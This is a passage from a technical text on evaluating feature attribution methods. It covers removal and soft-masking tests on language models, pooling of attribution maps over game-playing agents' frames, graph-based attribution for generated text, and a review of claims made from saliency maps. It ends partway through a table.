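Recent removal tests often use language models. To mask a token, the experimenter sets its whole embedding to zero and leaves the other tokens in place. Each token needs a single attribution to be ranked, so gradient methods first have to pool their values over the embedding dimensions.

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared nine attribution methods and a random order on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using three datasets. From Known 1000, a set of factual statements for the model to complete, they kept only those it completed correctly. From SQuAD v2.0, which contains questions about passages, they chose those with answers of one or two words. From IMDb, they took 1,000 short film reviews for the model to label as positive or negative. For SQuAD and IMDb, they masked only tokens in the passage or review, so the question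 and instructions stayed intact.

Two scores are based on the probability of the correct next token after masking. For "disruption", the highest-ranked tokens are masked, so a lower value is better. For "recovery", all the other tokens are masked, so a higher value is better. Each score is the area under the curve of this probability as the number of selected tokens grows, apparently expressed as a percentage of the original probability. The total score is recovery minus disruption.

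| Dataset | Ranking | Disruption | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known 1000 | Random | 14.22 | 22.78 | 8.56 |
| Known 1000 | Gradient-times-input | 12.58 | 21.27 | 8.69 |
| Known 1000 | IG | 9.92 | 24.49 | 14.57 |
| SQuAD v2.0 | Random | 50.64 | 52.39 | 1.75 |
| SQuAD v2.0 | Gradient-times-input | 34.07 | 63.22 | 29.15 |
| SQuAD v2.0 | IG | 17.92 | 79.53 | 61.61 |
| IMDb | Random | 84.44 | 85.93 | 1.49 |
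| IMDb | Gradient-times-input | 82.65 | 84.34 | 1.69 |
| IMDb | IG | 81.29 | 92.41 | 11.12 |

A random order should have a total of zero. Masking k random tokens out of n leaves n − k random tokens, so disruption and recovery average over the same kinds of masked text. The random total is close to zero for SQuAD and IMDb, but it is 8.56 for Known 1000. Rounding may explain this, because a single token is a large fraction of a short prompt. Whatever the cause, the random row is the right comparison, and by that comparison gradient-times-input did no better than chance on Known 1000 or IMDb.

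IG beat chance on all three datasets, and by a wide margin on SQuAD, where the answer usually depends on a few words of the passage. Methods had less room to stand out on IMDb, because the correct label kept about 85% of its probability on average even when tokens were masked at random. The plain gradient's totals on the three datasets were 10.80, −3.27 and 0.06, so it beat chance only on Known 1000.

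IG may have an advantage in this test, because the test masks inputs with a zero embedding, which is also the usual IG baseline for text. Jantsch and colleagues' own method, layer-wise target propagation (LTP), had the highest total on every dataset (28.09, 74.78 and 30.17). LTP passes the target backwards through a linearised version of the model. All of these figures come from a single run.

They repeated the test on other models. These are the totals for Known 1000:

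| Model | Random | Gradient-times-input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.56 | 8.69 | 14.57 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7.47 | 9.00 | 13.72 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6.71 | 11.87 | 28.42 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 8.12 | 7.41 | 8.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.79 | 5.40 | 9.10 |

IG beat gradient-times-input on all five models. Its good result on Mistral did not carry over to the two Qwen models, where it was no better than removing inputs in a random order.

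Jantsch and colleagues also compared the sum of each prompt's attributions with the target logit. For gradient-times-input, the average gap was 1.01 on a normalised scale. If the scale is relative to the logit, we would expect a gap of about 1 when the products add up to roughly zero, as they did in the earlier example of a normalised vector. The removal test can't detect this error because it uses only the ranking of the tokens by attribution.

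They acknowledge that zeroing can create unnatural inputs. As a check, they compared LTP's ranking of 1,024 attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, with a ranking from activation patching. Activation patching overwrites one internal component at a time and measures the change in output. The two rankings shared 14 of their top 20 heads. This supports LTP's ranking of the most important heads, but it doesn't show whether the results for input tokens depend on zeroing.

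### When a method keeps more of the text

Another version of the test uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. It rescales the attributions to lie between 0 and 1, then creates random versions of the text by keeping each token with a probability equal to its rescaled attribution, and measures how much the model's output changes. Huang and Chan (2026) found a serious flaw in this approach in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

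The test compares two probability distributions over the next token, P and Q, by their Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = √(½ × the sum over all tokens of (√p − √q)²)

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Let D₀ be the distance between the output for the original text and the output when every embedding is zero. The two measures are then:

- **Soft-NS (normalised soft sufficiency)** is 1 − D/D₀, or 0 if that is negative. Here D is the distance after keeping each token with a probability equal to its attribution.
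- **Soft-NC (normalised soft comprehensiveness)** is D/D₀, where D is the distance after removing each token with that probability.

Higher values are better for both measures. In the version of soft masking that Huang and Chan describe, each draw still leaves an embedding whole or sets it to zero. For that version, this casts doubt on the argument, made by supporters of these measures, that soft masking is less unnatural than removing a fixed set of tokens. Huang and Chan concede that the masked embeddings may differ from those of real text.

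The flaw is that a method with higher average attributions keeps more of the text. In the earlier five-input example, suppose that one method gives the inputs keeping probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, in proportion to their true contributions. It keeps one input on average, and the expected score is

4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 3

out of 10. A useless method that gives every input 0.5 keeps 2.5 inputs on average and has an expected score of 5. It looks more sufficient only because it removes less.

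Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every attribution s to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that the average keeping probability equals a target π:

(s₁^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

With π = 0.5, the first method needs a power of about 0.32. Its probabilities become 0.75, 0.68, 0.60, 0.48 and 0, and its expected score rises to 6.7. The useless method still has an expected score of 5, so the correct attributions now score higher. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

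The correction changes the ranking considerably. These are Soft-NS results for IMDb reviews. The uncorrected scores are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the corrected ones give the range over that model and Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Method | Words kept on average | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.48–0.59 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.40–0.55 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 | 0.46–0.59 |
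| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.48–0.57 |
| Gradient-times-input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.48–0.57 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.50–0.60 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.53–0.59 |

Random attributions ranked second before the correction and last on both models after it. Value zeroing, which zeroes each token's representation in turn and measures the effect, went from last place to first on one model and second on the other. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. It ranked first before the correction partly because it kept more than three times as many words as IG.

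The corrected Soft-NC results are less encouraging for gradient methods. Averaged over five datasets, IG and random attributions both scored 0.499 on one of the two smaller models, and gradient-times-input scored 0.493. On the other, the two gradient methods scored 0.864 and 0.878, against 0.779 for random. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, random attributions scored slightly higher than both. Grad-ELLM had the best average on all three models. But for at least the two smaller ones, Huang and Chan chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses by testing several settings with the same measures, which gives it an advantage.

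Results on one dataset also directly support the objection about unnatural inputs. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, gradient-times-input had a corrected Soft-NC of 2.20 on one model, and even random attributions scored 1.89. A value above 1 means that masking part of the text changed the output more than masking all of it. Missing information alone probably doesn't explain this, since the fully masked text contains even less information. It is more likely that the model responds erratically to text with gaps.

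Huang and Chan also ran a version of the test in which the attention weights stay fixed at their values for the original text. Masking a token then removes its content but can't shift attention to other tokens. In this version, gradient-times-input did better on average than random attributions on both measures and both models, although its advantage on Soft-NC was only 0.01 for one model. Some of its weaker results in the main test may therefore come from attention shifting after the masking, which a gradient at the original text can't fully account for.

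### Whether the rankings agree

Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion, masking or restoring 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the model's answer flipped. A good ranking produces many flips in deletion and few in insertion. These are the averages over IMDb, BoolQ and SST2, a set of single sentences labelled for sentiment:

| Test | Random | Gradient | Gradient-times-input | IG |
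|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, deletion (higher is better) | 0.231 | 0.246 | 0.265 | 0.245 |
| Llama, insertion (lower is better) | 0.213 | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.153 |
| Mistral, deletion (higher is better) | 0.238 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.252 |
| Mistral, insertion (lower is better) | 0.224 | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.152 |

All three gradient methods beat random order, but gradient-times-input beat IG in every row. This contradicts Jantsch and colleagues, who found IG ahead on every model. Even for deletion on IMDb reviews with the same Llama model, IG did better than random order in Jantsch and colleagues' test but slightly worse in Huang and Chan's (0.169 against 0.177).

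Several differences could explain this. Huang and Chan approximated IG with only 16 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed, so their IG attributions may be inaccurate. They also counted how often the answer changed, whereas Jantsch and colleagues measured probabilities, which can fall a long way before the answer changes. The two teams chose their reviews differently too. Finding out which of these differences matters would take a study that varied them one at a time.

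Pramanik and colleagues evaluated their own method, HETA, against nine others on four more models, using the uncorrected Soft-NC and Soft-NS. A ranking on these measures is hard to interpret without knowing how much text each method kept. They also ran a test with labelled answers, in which they put an irrelevant story before a science passage and subtracted the attribution on the story from the attribution on the relevant words. IG scored below zero on all four models, which suggests that it often highlighted the story. But HETA's scores in that test reach 5.10, and they shouldn't exceed 1, because its attributions can't be negative and should add up to 1 after normalisation. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the table is weak evidence about any of the methods.

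Removal tests haven't yet shown whether IG or gradient-times-input is better for language models in general. Someone choosing between them should run the test on their own model and task, and also remove inputs in random order for comparison.

### Replacing a token with a plausible one

Instead of blanking a token, we can ask how the output would change if we didn't know which token was there. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define a token's score as

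log [ P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown) ]

The denominator is an average over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by how likely each one is to fill the gap given the rest of the prompt. Unlikely replacements get little weight, so the strange texts they produce hardly affect the result.

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after the earlier prompt "The capital of France is" and 0 after the same prompt with any other country. If "France" is one of many plausible countries and has a weight of 10%, the denominator is 0.09, the ratio is 10 and the score is about 2.3. But if an earlier sentence makes "France" almost certain, the denominator is close to 0.9 and the score is near zero. Zeroing "France" in that longer prompt might still change the answer, so the two tests can disagree about the same token without either being wrong.

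The score can also be negative, which means the response would be more likely with other tokens in that position. In one case, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled reply to a prompt that began with the word "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. Part of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model answered more coherently when Shilpika and colleagues changed the word to "Sentence".

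The experiments cover seven prompts and eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Computing the score exactly requires evaluating every token in the vocabulary at each position, so it is more practical for checking a few suspected tokens than for ranking all the tokens in a long prompt.

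## How attributions are pooled over the frames where a behaviour occurs

A behaviour such as turning left at a door spans many frames, each with its own attribution map. Pooling combines these maps into one. The choice of frames, the comparison and the averaging rule can each change which feature ranks first in the pooled map.

### From a behaviour to a pooled map

The procedure has six steps:

1. Define the behaviour by a rule, before looking at any maps. A program can apply the rule "the agent chooses left within five tiles of a door", but not "the agent seems drawn to doors".
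2. Mark every frame that satisfies the rule as a behaviour frame, and choose comparable frames without the behaviour as control frames.
3. Choose a target score, usually the action's logit minus the average logit of its alternatives.
4. Compute an attribution map for each frame.
5. Align objects that move, so that the ball in one frame is pooled with the ball in the next.
6. Pool the maps.

The rule for selecting frames should be set before looking at the pooled map, because adjusting it until the map looks sensible means choosing the result. The rule should also exclude actions that the network didn't choose. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied agents that play Atari video games and take a random action 10% of the time. A random left turn would satisfy a rule about left turns, but nothing in the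 frame explains it.

The target score needs care for these agents because their outputs are Q-values, predictions of the long-term reward after each action. Lapuschkin and colleagues observed that the Q-values of different actions usually differ only slightly in a trained network. If they are 10.2 for left and 10.0 for both right and staying put, a map of the first value alone would mostly explain why the agent expects a high reward, because only 0.2 of that value favours left over the other actions. As with logits, attributing the difference between two actions' values removes the shared part.

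The relative spread of the Q-values also helps in choosing frames:

Δq = (largest Q-value − smallest Q-value) / largest Q-value

In the example, Δq is about 0.02. Lapuschkin and colleagues tracked Δq in Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. For a fully trained agent, Δq was close to zero except when the ball had fallen to a height where the agent had to act. In most other frames the choice of action hardly mattered, so a map of why the agent moved left would explain only a tiny difference.

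### Moving objects

If we average the maps pixel by pixel, a ball that crosses the screen leaves a faint smear, while a score display that never moves stays sharp. One remedy is to pool by object. Lapuschkin and colleagues drew a box around the ball and another around the paddle, each with a margin of two pixels, and computed

r = (attribution in the box / attribution in the whole frame) × (area of the frame / area of the box)

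A value of 1 means the object has an average amount of attribution for its size. If a ball's 36-pixel box receives 10% of the attribution in an 84 × 84 pixel frame, its value is 0.10 × 7,056/36 = 19.6.

Dividing an object's total attribution by its area gives the average attribution per pixel. Without this division, a wall of bricks can have the largest total just because it covers the most pixels. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) uses totals. This is reasonable for comparing agents on the same images, where the wall has the same size for every agent, but it would be less reasonable for ranking the wall against the ball.

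Using boxes can also exclude important frames. Both teams leave out frames in which the objects they are measuring overlap, since the attribution there could belong to either. In Breakout, the paddle received strong attribution only briefly, when the falling ball was close to it, so its average may be missing some of the frames that matter most for moving the paddle.

### Earlier frames as inputs

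A single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so many agents receive several recent frames at once. The agents that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied received four, so an attribution map for them has four values at each screen position. The published heatmaps show the sum of these values.

Adding signed attributions across time lags can hide a feature the network uses. Suppose the target score contains the term 2 × (position now − position before), and an object stays at position 5. Gradient-times-input gives 10 to its current position and −10 to its earlier one. These sum to zero, although the network uses both to detect that the object is not moving. The version of LRP used for the published heatmaps gives no negative values when the Q-value is positive, so nothing cancels, but the sum still hides whether the attribution belongs to the present or the past. It is safer to pool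 each time lag separately and add the lags afterwards, if at all.

Agents with memory are harder to handle because the current frame is only part of their input. For example, an agent's memory might be h = 0.9 × (previous h) + x, where x is a number computed from the current frame, and its target score might be h. If x has been 1 for a long time, the score is close to 10. The current frame contributes 1 and the earlier frames together contribute 9, so a map of the current frame covers only a tenth of the score. To cover the rest, we can treat the whole sequence of frames as the input and backpropagate through the memory, or at least report how much of the score is attributed to the memory.

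### Pooling rules

Suppose three features receive these attributions in four behaviour frames:

| Rule | A: 3, 3, −3, −3 | B: 1, 1, 1, 1 | C: 0, 0, 0, 8 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |
| Mean of absolute values | 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Median | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |

The mean measures how much a feature adds to the target score per frame. It is the only one of these rules that preserves completeness, so if each frame's attributions add up to a change in score, the features' mean attributions add up to the average change. But one extreme frame can determine the ranking, as it does for C.

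The mean of absolute values measures how strongly a feature moves the score, in either direction. Taking absolute values discards the sign, as it does for colour channels, and noise does not average out. If a feature's attributions are only noise with a standard deviation of 1, their mean approaches zero as the number of frames grows, but the mean of their absolute values approaches about 0.8.

The median describes a typical frame. It is zero for any feature that has an effect in fewer than half of the frames, however large the effect, so it would miss a rare cue that triggers the behaviour on its own.

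*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2026) combines two rules to decide which parts of a time series a classifier needs. One ranks features by the absolute value of the mean, which plays down features with mixed signs. The other ranks them by the mean of the absolute values, which favours the most active ones. The method keeps only features near the top of both rankings. For the three features above, the first ranking is C, B, A and the second is A, C, B. If the cutoff is the top two, only C is kept, even though it does nothing in three frames out of four. Requiring both rules to agree therefore doesn't protect against a single extreme case.

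The method also averages signed attributions over time within each series before it applies either rule. If a sensor raises the score and then lowers it by the same amount, its average is zero, and taking absolute values afterwards can't recover its contribution. The method computes attributions by replacing features and rerunning the classifier, not from gradients, but the pooling arithmetic is the same.

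Rescaling the maps before pooling them also affects the result. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute value before drawing it. If we do that to the four frames above and then take the mean, A scores 0.16, B 0.28 and C 0.25, so B now ranks above C. Rescaling gives every frame about equal weight, even those in which nothing affected the score much.

### When gradients and inputs vary together

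It is tempting to save storage by averaging the gradients over all frames, averaging the frames, and multiplying the two averages. The result generally differs from the mean of gradient-times-input. If g is a feature's gradient and x its value, then over any set of frames

mean of g·x = (mean of g) × (mean of x) + covariance of g and x

This follows from writing each g and each x as its mean plus a deviation and multiplying them. The deviations average to zero, so the two cross terms vanish from the average, leaving the product of the means plus the covariance, which is the average product of the deviations.

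Suppose an agent moves a paddle to follow a ball, and the input x is 1 when the ball is to the right of the paddle and −1 when it is to the left. The target score is always the logit of "right" minus that of "left", and its gradient with respect to x is 3. For two frames with the ball on the right and two with it on the left, gradient-times-input gives 3, 3, −3 and −3 (feature A in the table). The mean is 0, although the ball's position decides every move.

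If the target is instead the chosen action's logit minus the other's, the gradient becomes −3 in the frames where the paddle moves left. The product of gradient and position is then 3 in every frame, so its mean is also 3. But the average gradient and the average position are both 0, so the product of the means is 0 and the mean of 3 comes entirely from the covariance.

The covariance is zero for anything that has the same value in every frame, so the shortcut is exact for a wall that never changes. It can be badly wrong for the objects that an agent responds to.

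### Why behaviour frames need controls

A map pooled only over behaviour frames doesn't show what is special about them. Suppose an agent's score for turning left is

5 × wall + 2 × door − 6

where each feature is 1 if it is in view and 0 if not. The wall is always in view. The score is 1 when there is a door and −1 when there isn't, so the agent turns left only at doors. Gradient-times-input, pooled over the left turns, gives 5 to the wall and 2 to the door. The wall does contribute more to the score than the door, compared with an empty scene. But it contributes just as much when the agent goes straight on, so it can't explain why the agent turns at some times and not at others.

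Control frames supply the missing comparison. Let F be the target score, and compute IG for a behaviour frame b with a control frame c as the baseline. By completeness, the attributions add up to F(b) − F(c). Now average over every pair of a behaviour frame and a control frame. Each behaviour frame appears equally often, and so does each control frame, so

sum of the pooled attributions = mean of F over behaviour frames − mean of F over control frames

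In the example, the wall now gets 0 because it doesn't change between the frames, and the door gets 2. These attributions sum to 2, the difference between the scores of 1 and −1. With 200 frames of each kind there are 40,000 pairs, but a random sample of them is enough, as in expected gradients.

A simpler alternative is to compute the maps from a zero baseline, pool them within each set, and subtract one pooled map from the other. The total is the same, because the score at zero cancels, but it can be divided differently among the features. If the score is wall × door, IG from zero gives ½ to each feature when the door is in view and nothing to either when it isn't. The subtraction therefore gives ½ to the wall, although the wall is the same in both sets. IG from a control frame attributes the whole difference to the door.

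Control frames also reduce the problem of black pixels getting no attribution. In Breakout, a skilled agent digs a tunnel through the bricks, and the tunnel appears as a strip of black pixels. If the control frames come from before the agent dug the tunnel, they have bricks in the same place, so the tunnel can get attribution.

The choice of control frames determines what the map explains. If the controls come from all over the level, the map explains why the agent goes left here and not elsewhere, so anything that tends to differ between places can get credit, including the scenery. If the controls are frames in front of closed doors, the map explains why the agent goes left at an open door and not at a closed one. Closely matched frames also produce halfway points that look less strange than an overlay of two different rooms.

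### What the comparison leaves open about cause

The total is sometimes positive by construction. If the target score F is the logit of left minus that of the best alternative, and the behaviour frames are those in which left has the highest logit, then F is positive in every behaviour frame and negative or zero in every control frame. A positive total is then no evidence that the agent responds to anything interesting, and only how the total is divided among features can be informative.

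Even that division doesn't show what would happen if a feature were missing. Suppose the score is the smaller of door + lamp and 1, and both features are present (1) in the behaviour frames and absent (0) in the controls. IG attributes ½ to each. Removing only the door would leave the score at 1, because the lamp is enough. Testing whether the agent would still turn left requires removing the door and letting the agent act.

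The behaviour can also cause differences between the two sets of frames. Once the agent has begun to turn, its view shifts, so the behaviour frames no longer match the controls. If the network uses the shifted view to keep turning, IG correctly attributes the continued turning to that view, but the shifted view didn't start the turn.

### The onset of a behaviour and its continuation

Pooling the first frame of each run of the behaviour separately from the rest helps distinguish what starts the behaviour from what keeps it going. Suppose a turn lasts 30 frames. In the first frame, the door gets an attribution of 6 and the tilted view gets 0. In each of the other 29, the door gets 0 and the tilted view gets 2. The means over all 30 frames are 0.2 for the door and 1.9 for the tilted view, so the door, which started the turn, almost disappears from the pooled map.

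In a game of Breakout with random actions switched off, an agent moved its paddle right to intercept a ball, missed, and ended up with the paddle half hidden at the edge of the screen. The picture then stopped changing, so the network kept choosing "right" and the game stalled. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the paddle's attribution peaked about ten time steps before the deadlock and became minimal once the ball was gone. In a long enough recording, most of the frames labelled "right" would come from the deadlock, and the paddle would look almost irrelevant to moving right in the pooled map.

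Good control frames for the onset are moments when the agent could have started the behaviour but didn't. The frames just before the onset are also useful, because they share its background. But an agent with memory may have received the decisive information much earlier, and then both the onset and the frame before it would come too late to capture it.

### Neighbouring frames are not independent

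A frame and its successor are nearly identical, and so usually are their maps. A thousand frames therefore contain much less information than a thousand separate observations. If n frames come from episodes of m frames each, and attributions within an episode have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations for the mean is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Ten episodes of 100 frames, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same episode, give an effective sample size of 1,000/50.5, or about 20. Error bars that treat the frames as independent would be about seven times too narrow.

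Resampling whole episodes avoids estimating ρ. We draw ten episodes at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and pool the maps from all their frames. We repeat this a thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the pooled map depends on which episodes occurred. If the door ranks first in only 60% of the resamples, its rank is too unstable to count as a finding. This method does not work with only three episodes, however many frames they contain.

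The right unit to resample also depends on the claim. Resampling episodes tests a claim about one trained agent. Testing a claim about a training method requires several agents trained from different random starts, because more frames from one agent can't show what another would do. Beylier and colleagues, for example, compare four training algorithms using ten agents for each.

### When one mean mixes several strategies

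An agent may turn left because of a door in half of the frames and because of a coin in the other half. The mean map then shows both at half strength, though no single frame does. Clustering the maps before pooling them can separate the two cases.

Lapuschkin and colleagues do this with spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. They use LRP maps instead of gradient maps, though the clustering works with any kind. It has four main steps:

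1. Compute a map for each input.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size, such as 20 by 20, by adding up the attributions in each cell of a grid.
3. Link each map to the few others that resemble it most.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links, and use them to estimate the number of clusters.

For the last step, W is a matrix with a 1 for each linked pair of maps and a 0 elsewhere, and D is a diagonal matrix of each map's number of links. The matrix D − W has one eigenvalue of exactly zero for each connected group of maps that has no links to the rest. With four maps linked in two separate pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two clusters. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so analysts look for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. The published analysis uses a rescaled version of this matrix.

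SpRAy was first useful for image classifiers. It revealed that an older classifier, based on Fisher vectors, recognised horses in the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs in four ways: by a horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, and by a photographer's source tag, which formed separate clusters for upright and wide pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag. Adding it to a picture of a car changed the classifier's answer from car to horse.

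A plain mean would have helped here too, because the classifier's average map for horses was strong in the bottom left corner, where the tag is. But the average couldn't show that the classifier relied on the tag in only some of the pictures and on hurdles in others.

The method also revealed a cue that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected the maps for all 20 classes by hand. A neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the strips added at the top and bottom to make each picture square. These strips copied the colours at the picture's edge, so they were plain blue for planes in flight. When the researchers filled the strips with random noise, the aeroplane score fell more than with any other filling they tried.

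### Clusters that are not strategies

The same analysis of about 95 seconds of play in each of two Atari games gave more ambiguous results. In Breakout, the maps fell into two or three clusters. One covered the early game, when the wall was mostly intact, and another covered the end, when the ball was bouncing above the wall. These two clusters match a real change in how the agent plays.

The attribution maps for Video Pinball formed three main clusters. One came from the opening phase, in which the agent steers the ball to a target at the top right. The other two came from a later phase, in which the ball moves up and down through a target at the top left. One of these contained the frames with the ball high on the screen, and the other contained the frames with the ball low. The agent was following the same plan in both, and the maps differed because the ball had moved. Aligning the maps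 by object before clustering would remove at least part of this difference.

Clusters can also form simply because frames are close in time. A frame's closest matches are often the frames just before and after it, so the links tend to join stretches of continuous play. With only one recording of each game, we cannot tell a strategy the agent returns to from a stage it passed through once. The clusters would be more convincing if they were built from several episodes, with links allowed only between frames from different episodes.

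The LRP results don't carry over to gradient-times-input either, because the Atari maps don't use the epsilon variant of LRP. The rule used in the lowest layer divides attribution among pixels according to the squared weights, regardless of the pixels' values. The black tunnel in Breakout can therefore receive attribution, though some of it may belong to bricks next to the tunnel.

Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the Breakout analysis with plain gradients and found that the tunnel never stood out, while the area around the ball had higher values than the ball itself. They interpret these values as showing where the ball would have to be to change the score most. This is a reasonable reading of a sensitivity map, and it means that clustering gradient maps could group the same frames differently from clustering LRP maps.

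### Labelling features with actions

A behaviour can also be summarised without pooling maps. In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) use the attributions in each frame to predict the agent's action, and pool only how often the predictions are correct. They compute every feature's attribution for every action and label the feature with the action for which its attribution is highest. In Pac-Man, a food pellet to the west of the agent would ideally be labelled "west". They call this behaviour-level attribution.

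The predicted move is then the label with the largest total weight. The weights are either equal for all features within a certain distance of the agent or fall off with distance. With equal weights, if three nearby pellets have the label "west" and one has "north", the predicted move is west. The agreement score is the share of frames in which the prediction matches the agent's choice.

Each label depends on a comparison between actions, so a shift shared by all the logits doesn't change it. But a pellet that slightly favours west counts as much in the vote as one that strongly favours it.

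Chen and colleagues tested five attribution methods on 7,419 frames from 30 matches of a simplified Pac-Man, and on 6,000 frames from 20 matches of each of three Atari games. Occlusion, applied to one feature at a time, had the highest agreement in most cases, ahead of the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG. They suggest that the gradient-based averages include inputs that make no sense in the game, and they consider the all-zero baseline they used for IG meaningless there. Control frames might help here, but Chen and colleagues didn't try them.

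High agreement would not prove that the attributions are faithful. A program that moves towards the nearest food, without using the network, would also predict many of a good player's moves. The voting rule already includes some of this knowledge because it favours nearby features. Comparing the rule with such a program would show how much the attributions add.

### Profiles tracked through training

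Pooled attributions can also show how an agent changes as it learns. Beylier and colleagues average each object's attribution over 50 fixed game images and recompute the averages throughout training. They call the result an attention profile, although it measures attribution and the agents need not have an attention mechanism. Because the images stay the same, any change in the profile comes from changes in the network's weights. They mainly use LRP, but repeat their key comparisons of Atari agents using gradients, SmoothGrad and a method that perturbs the image.

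In Breakout, attribution first shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle for agents trained with each of four algorithms, before their results had noticeably improved. The agents later diverged, with the bricks ending at about 60% of the attribution for the two algorithms that learn Q-values (DQN and QR-DQN) and about 20% for the two that learn a policy directly (A2C and PPO). The result of a separate test with recoloured bricks is consistent with this difference.

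Across four Atari games, profiles were more alike within an algorithm than between algorithms. Separation ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, where 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. The reported p-value of 0.01 for every game is the smallest possible, since the test compared the real grouping with only 99 random ones.

These profiles describe an agent's general tendencies rather than one behaviour, because the 50 images include frames with different actions. A profile therefore can't explain why an agent moves left. Separate profiles for behaviour frames and control frames would be easy to compute, as long as both sets stay fixed during training. However, an agent early in training might never reach the situations in these frames, in which case its profile would describe responses to inputs it doesn't meet in its own play. Beylier and colleagues checked for this kind of problem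 by also generating new images at each evaluation, and got similar results.

### Influence through earlier outputs

The same pooling problem arises with generated text. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. To explain a whole answer, people commonly compute each answer token's attributions to the prompt and add them up. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that this discards any influence the prompt has through earlier generated tokens.

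Suppose a model answers a maths problem in two sentences. The first states an intermediate result that depends only on sentence 1 of the prompt. The second states the final answer, with 80% of its attribution going to the intermediate result and 20% to sentence 2 of the prompt. If we count only the answer's direct attributions to the prompt, sentence 2 gets 20% and sentence 1 gets nothing. But the answer also depends on sentence 1 through the intermediate result, and multiplying the attributions along that path gives sentence 1 a share of 0.8 × 1 = 80%.

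The method that Walker and Ewetz propose, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), does this for all routes at once. It sets negative attributions to zero and rescales each generated token's attributions so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence along routes of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms because influence runs only from earlier tokens to later ones. The shares of the prompt tokens in any one generated token add up to 1.

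CAGE treats influence as passing along in fixed proportions, which Walker and Ewetz describe as an abstraction, not an account of the model's internal computation. It also loses information by discarding negative attributions. If a warning in the prompt lowers the probability of a wrong intermediate step, the warning's attribution to that step is negative, so CAGE doesn't pass it on.

They tested the method on maths problems with irrelevant sentences added. Their coverage score is the fraction of relevant sentences whose share of the attribution lies within 50% of an equal share. On average over five attribution methods and four models, CAGE improved coverage by 40%. With IG, the results were mixed:

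| Model | Direct attributions | CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.551 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.382 | 0.414 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 |

Each IG figure is an average over 250 problems, with a standard error of slightly less than 0.02. Only the gain for Llama 3 3B is clearly larger than the standard error, though comparing the two methods problem by problem could reveal smaller differences. In deletion tests, CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons that Walker and Ewetz report in their main results. With IG on the maths problems, it improved the area under the curve by only 0.008 to 0.028.

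An agent's earlier actions also affect its later ones, but most of that influence passes through the game. For example, walking into a corridor at step 5 affects what is on the screen at step 20. A backward pass can't measure this link between an action and a later frame because it lies outside the network. When a model generates text, by contrast, its earlier outputs become part of its input, so a backward pass can attribute later tokens to them. Measuring the full influence of an agent's action would require knowing how the game responds to a different action.

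## What interventions on agents show about their attributions

Experimenters can test an attribution more strongly on an agent in a game or simulator than on a photograph. They can move or delete an object in the environment, let the environment render the new scene, and watch what the agent does next. With a photograph, they can usually change only the pixels, and the edited image may look like nothing in the training data. If an attribution map seems to show that an agent aims at a gap in a wall, experimenters can move the gap and check whether the agent aims at the new position. They can also edit the network and see which part of the behaviour changes.

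### Claims made from attribution maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) that researchers had rarely run such checks. They reviewed 90 papers, 11 of which used attribution maps to support claims about how a game-playing agent behaves. All 46 of these claims took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on.

| Map type | How it works | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with a further experiment |
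|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | Takes the gradient of the outputs with respect to the recent frames | 21 | 19 | 0 |
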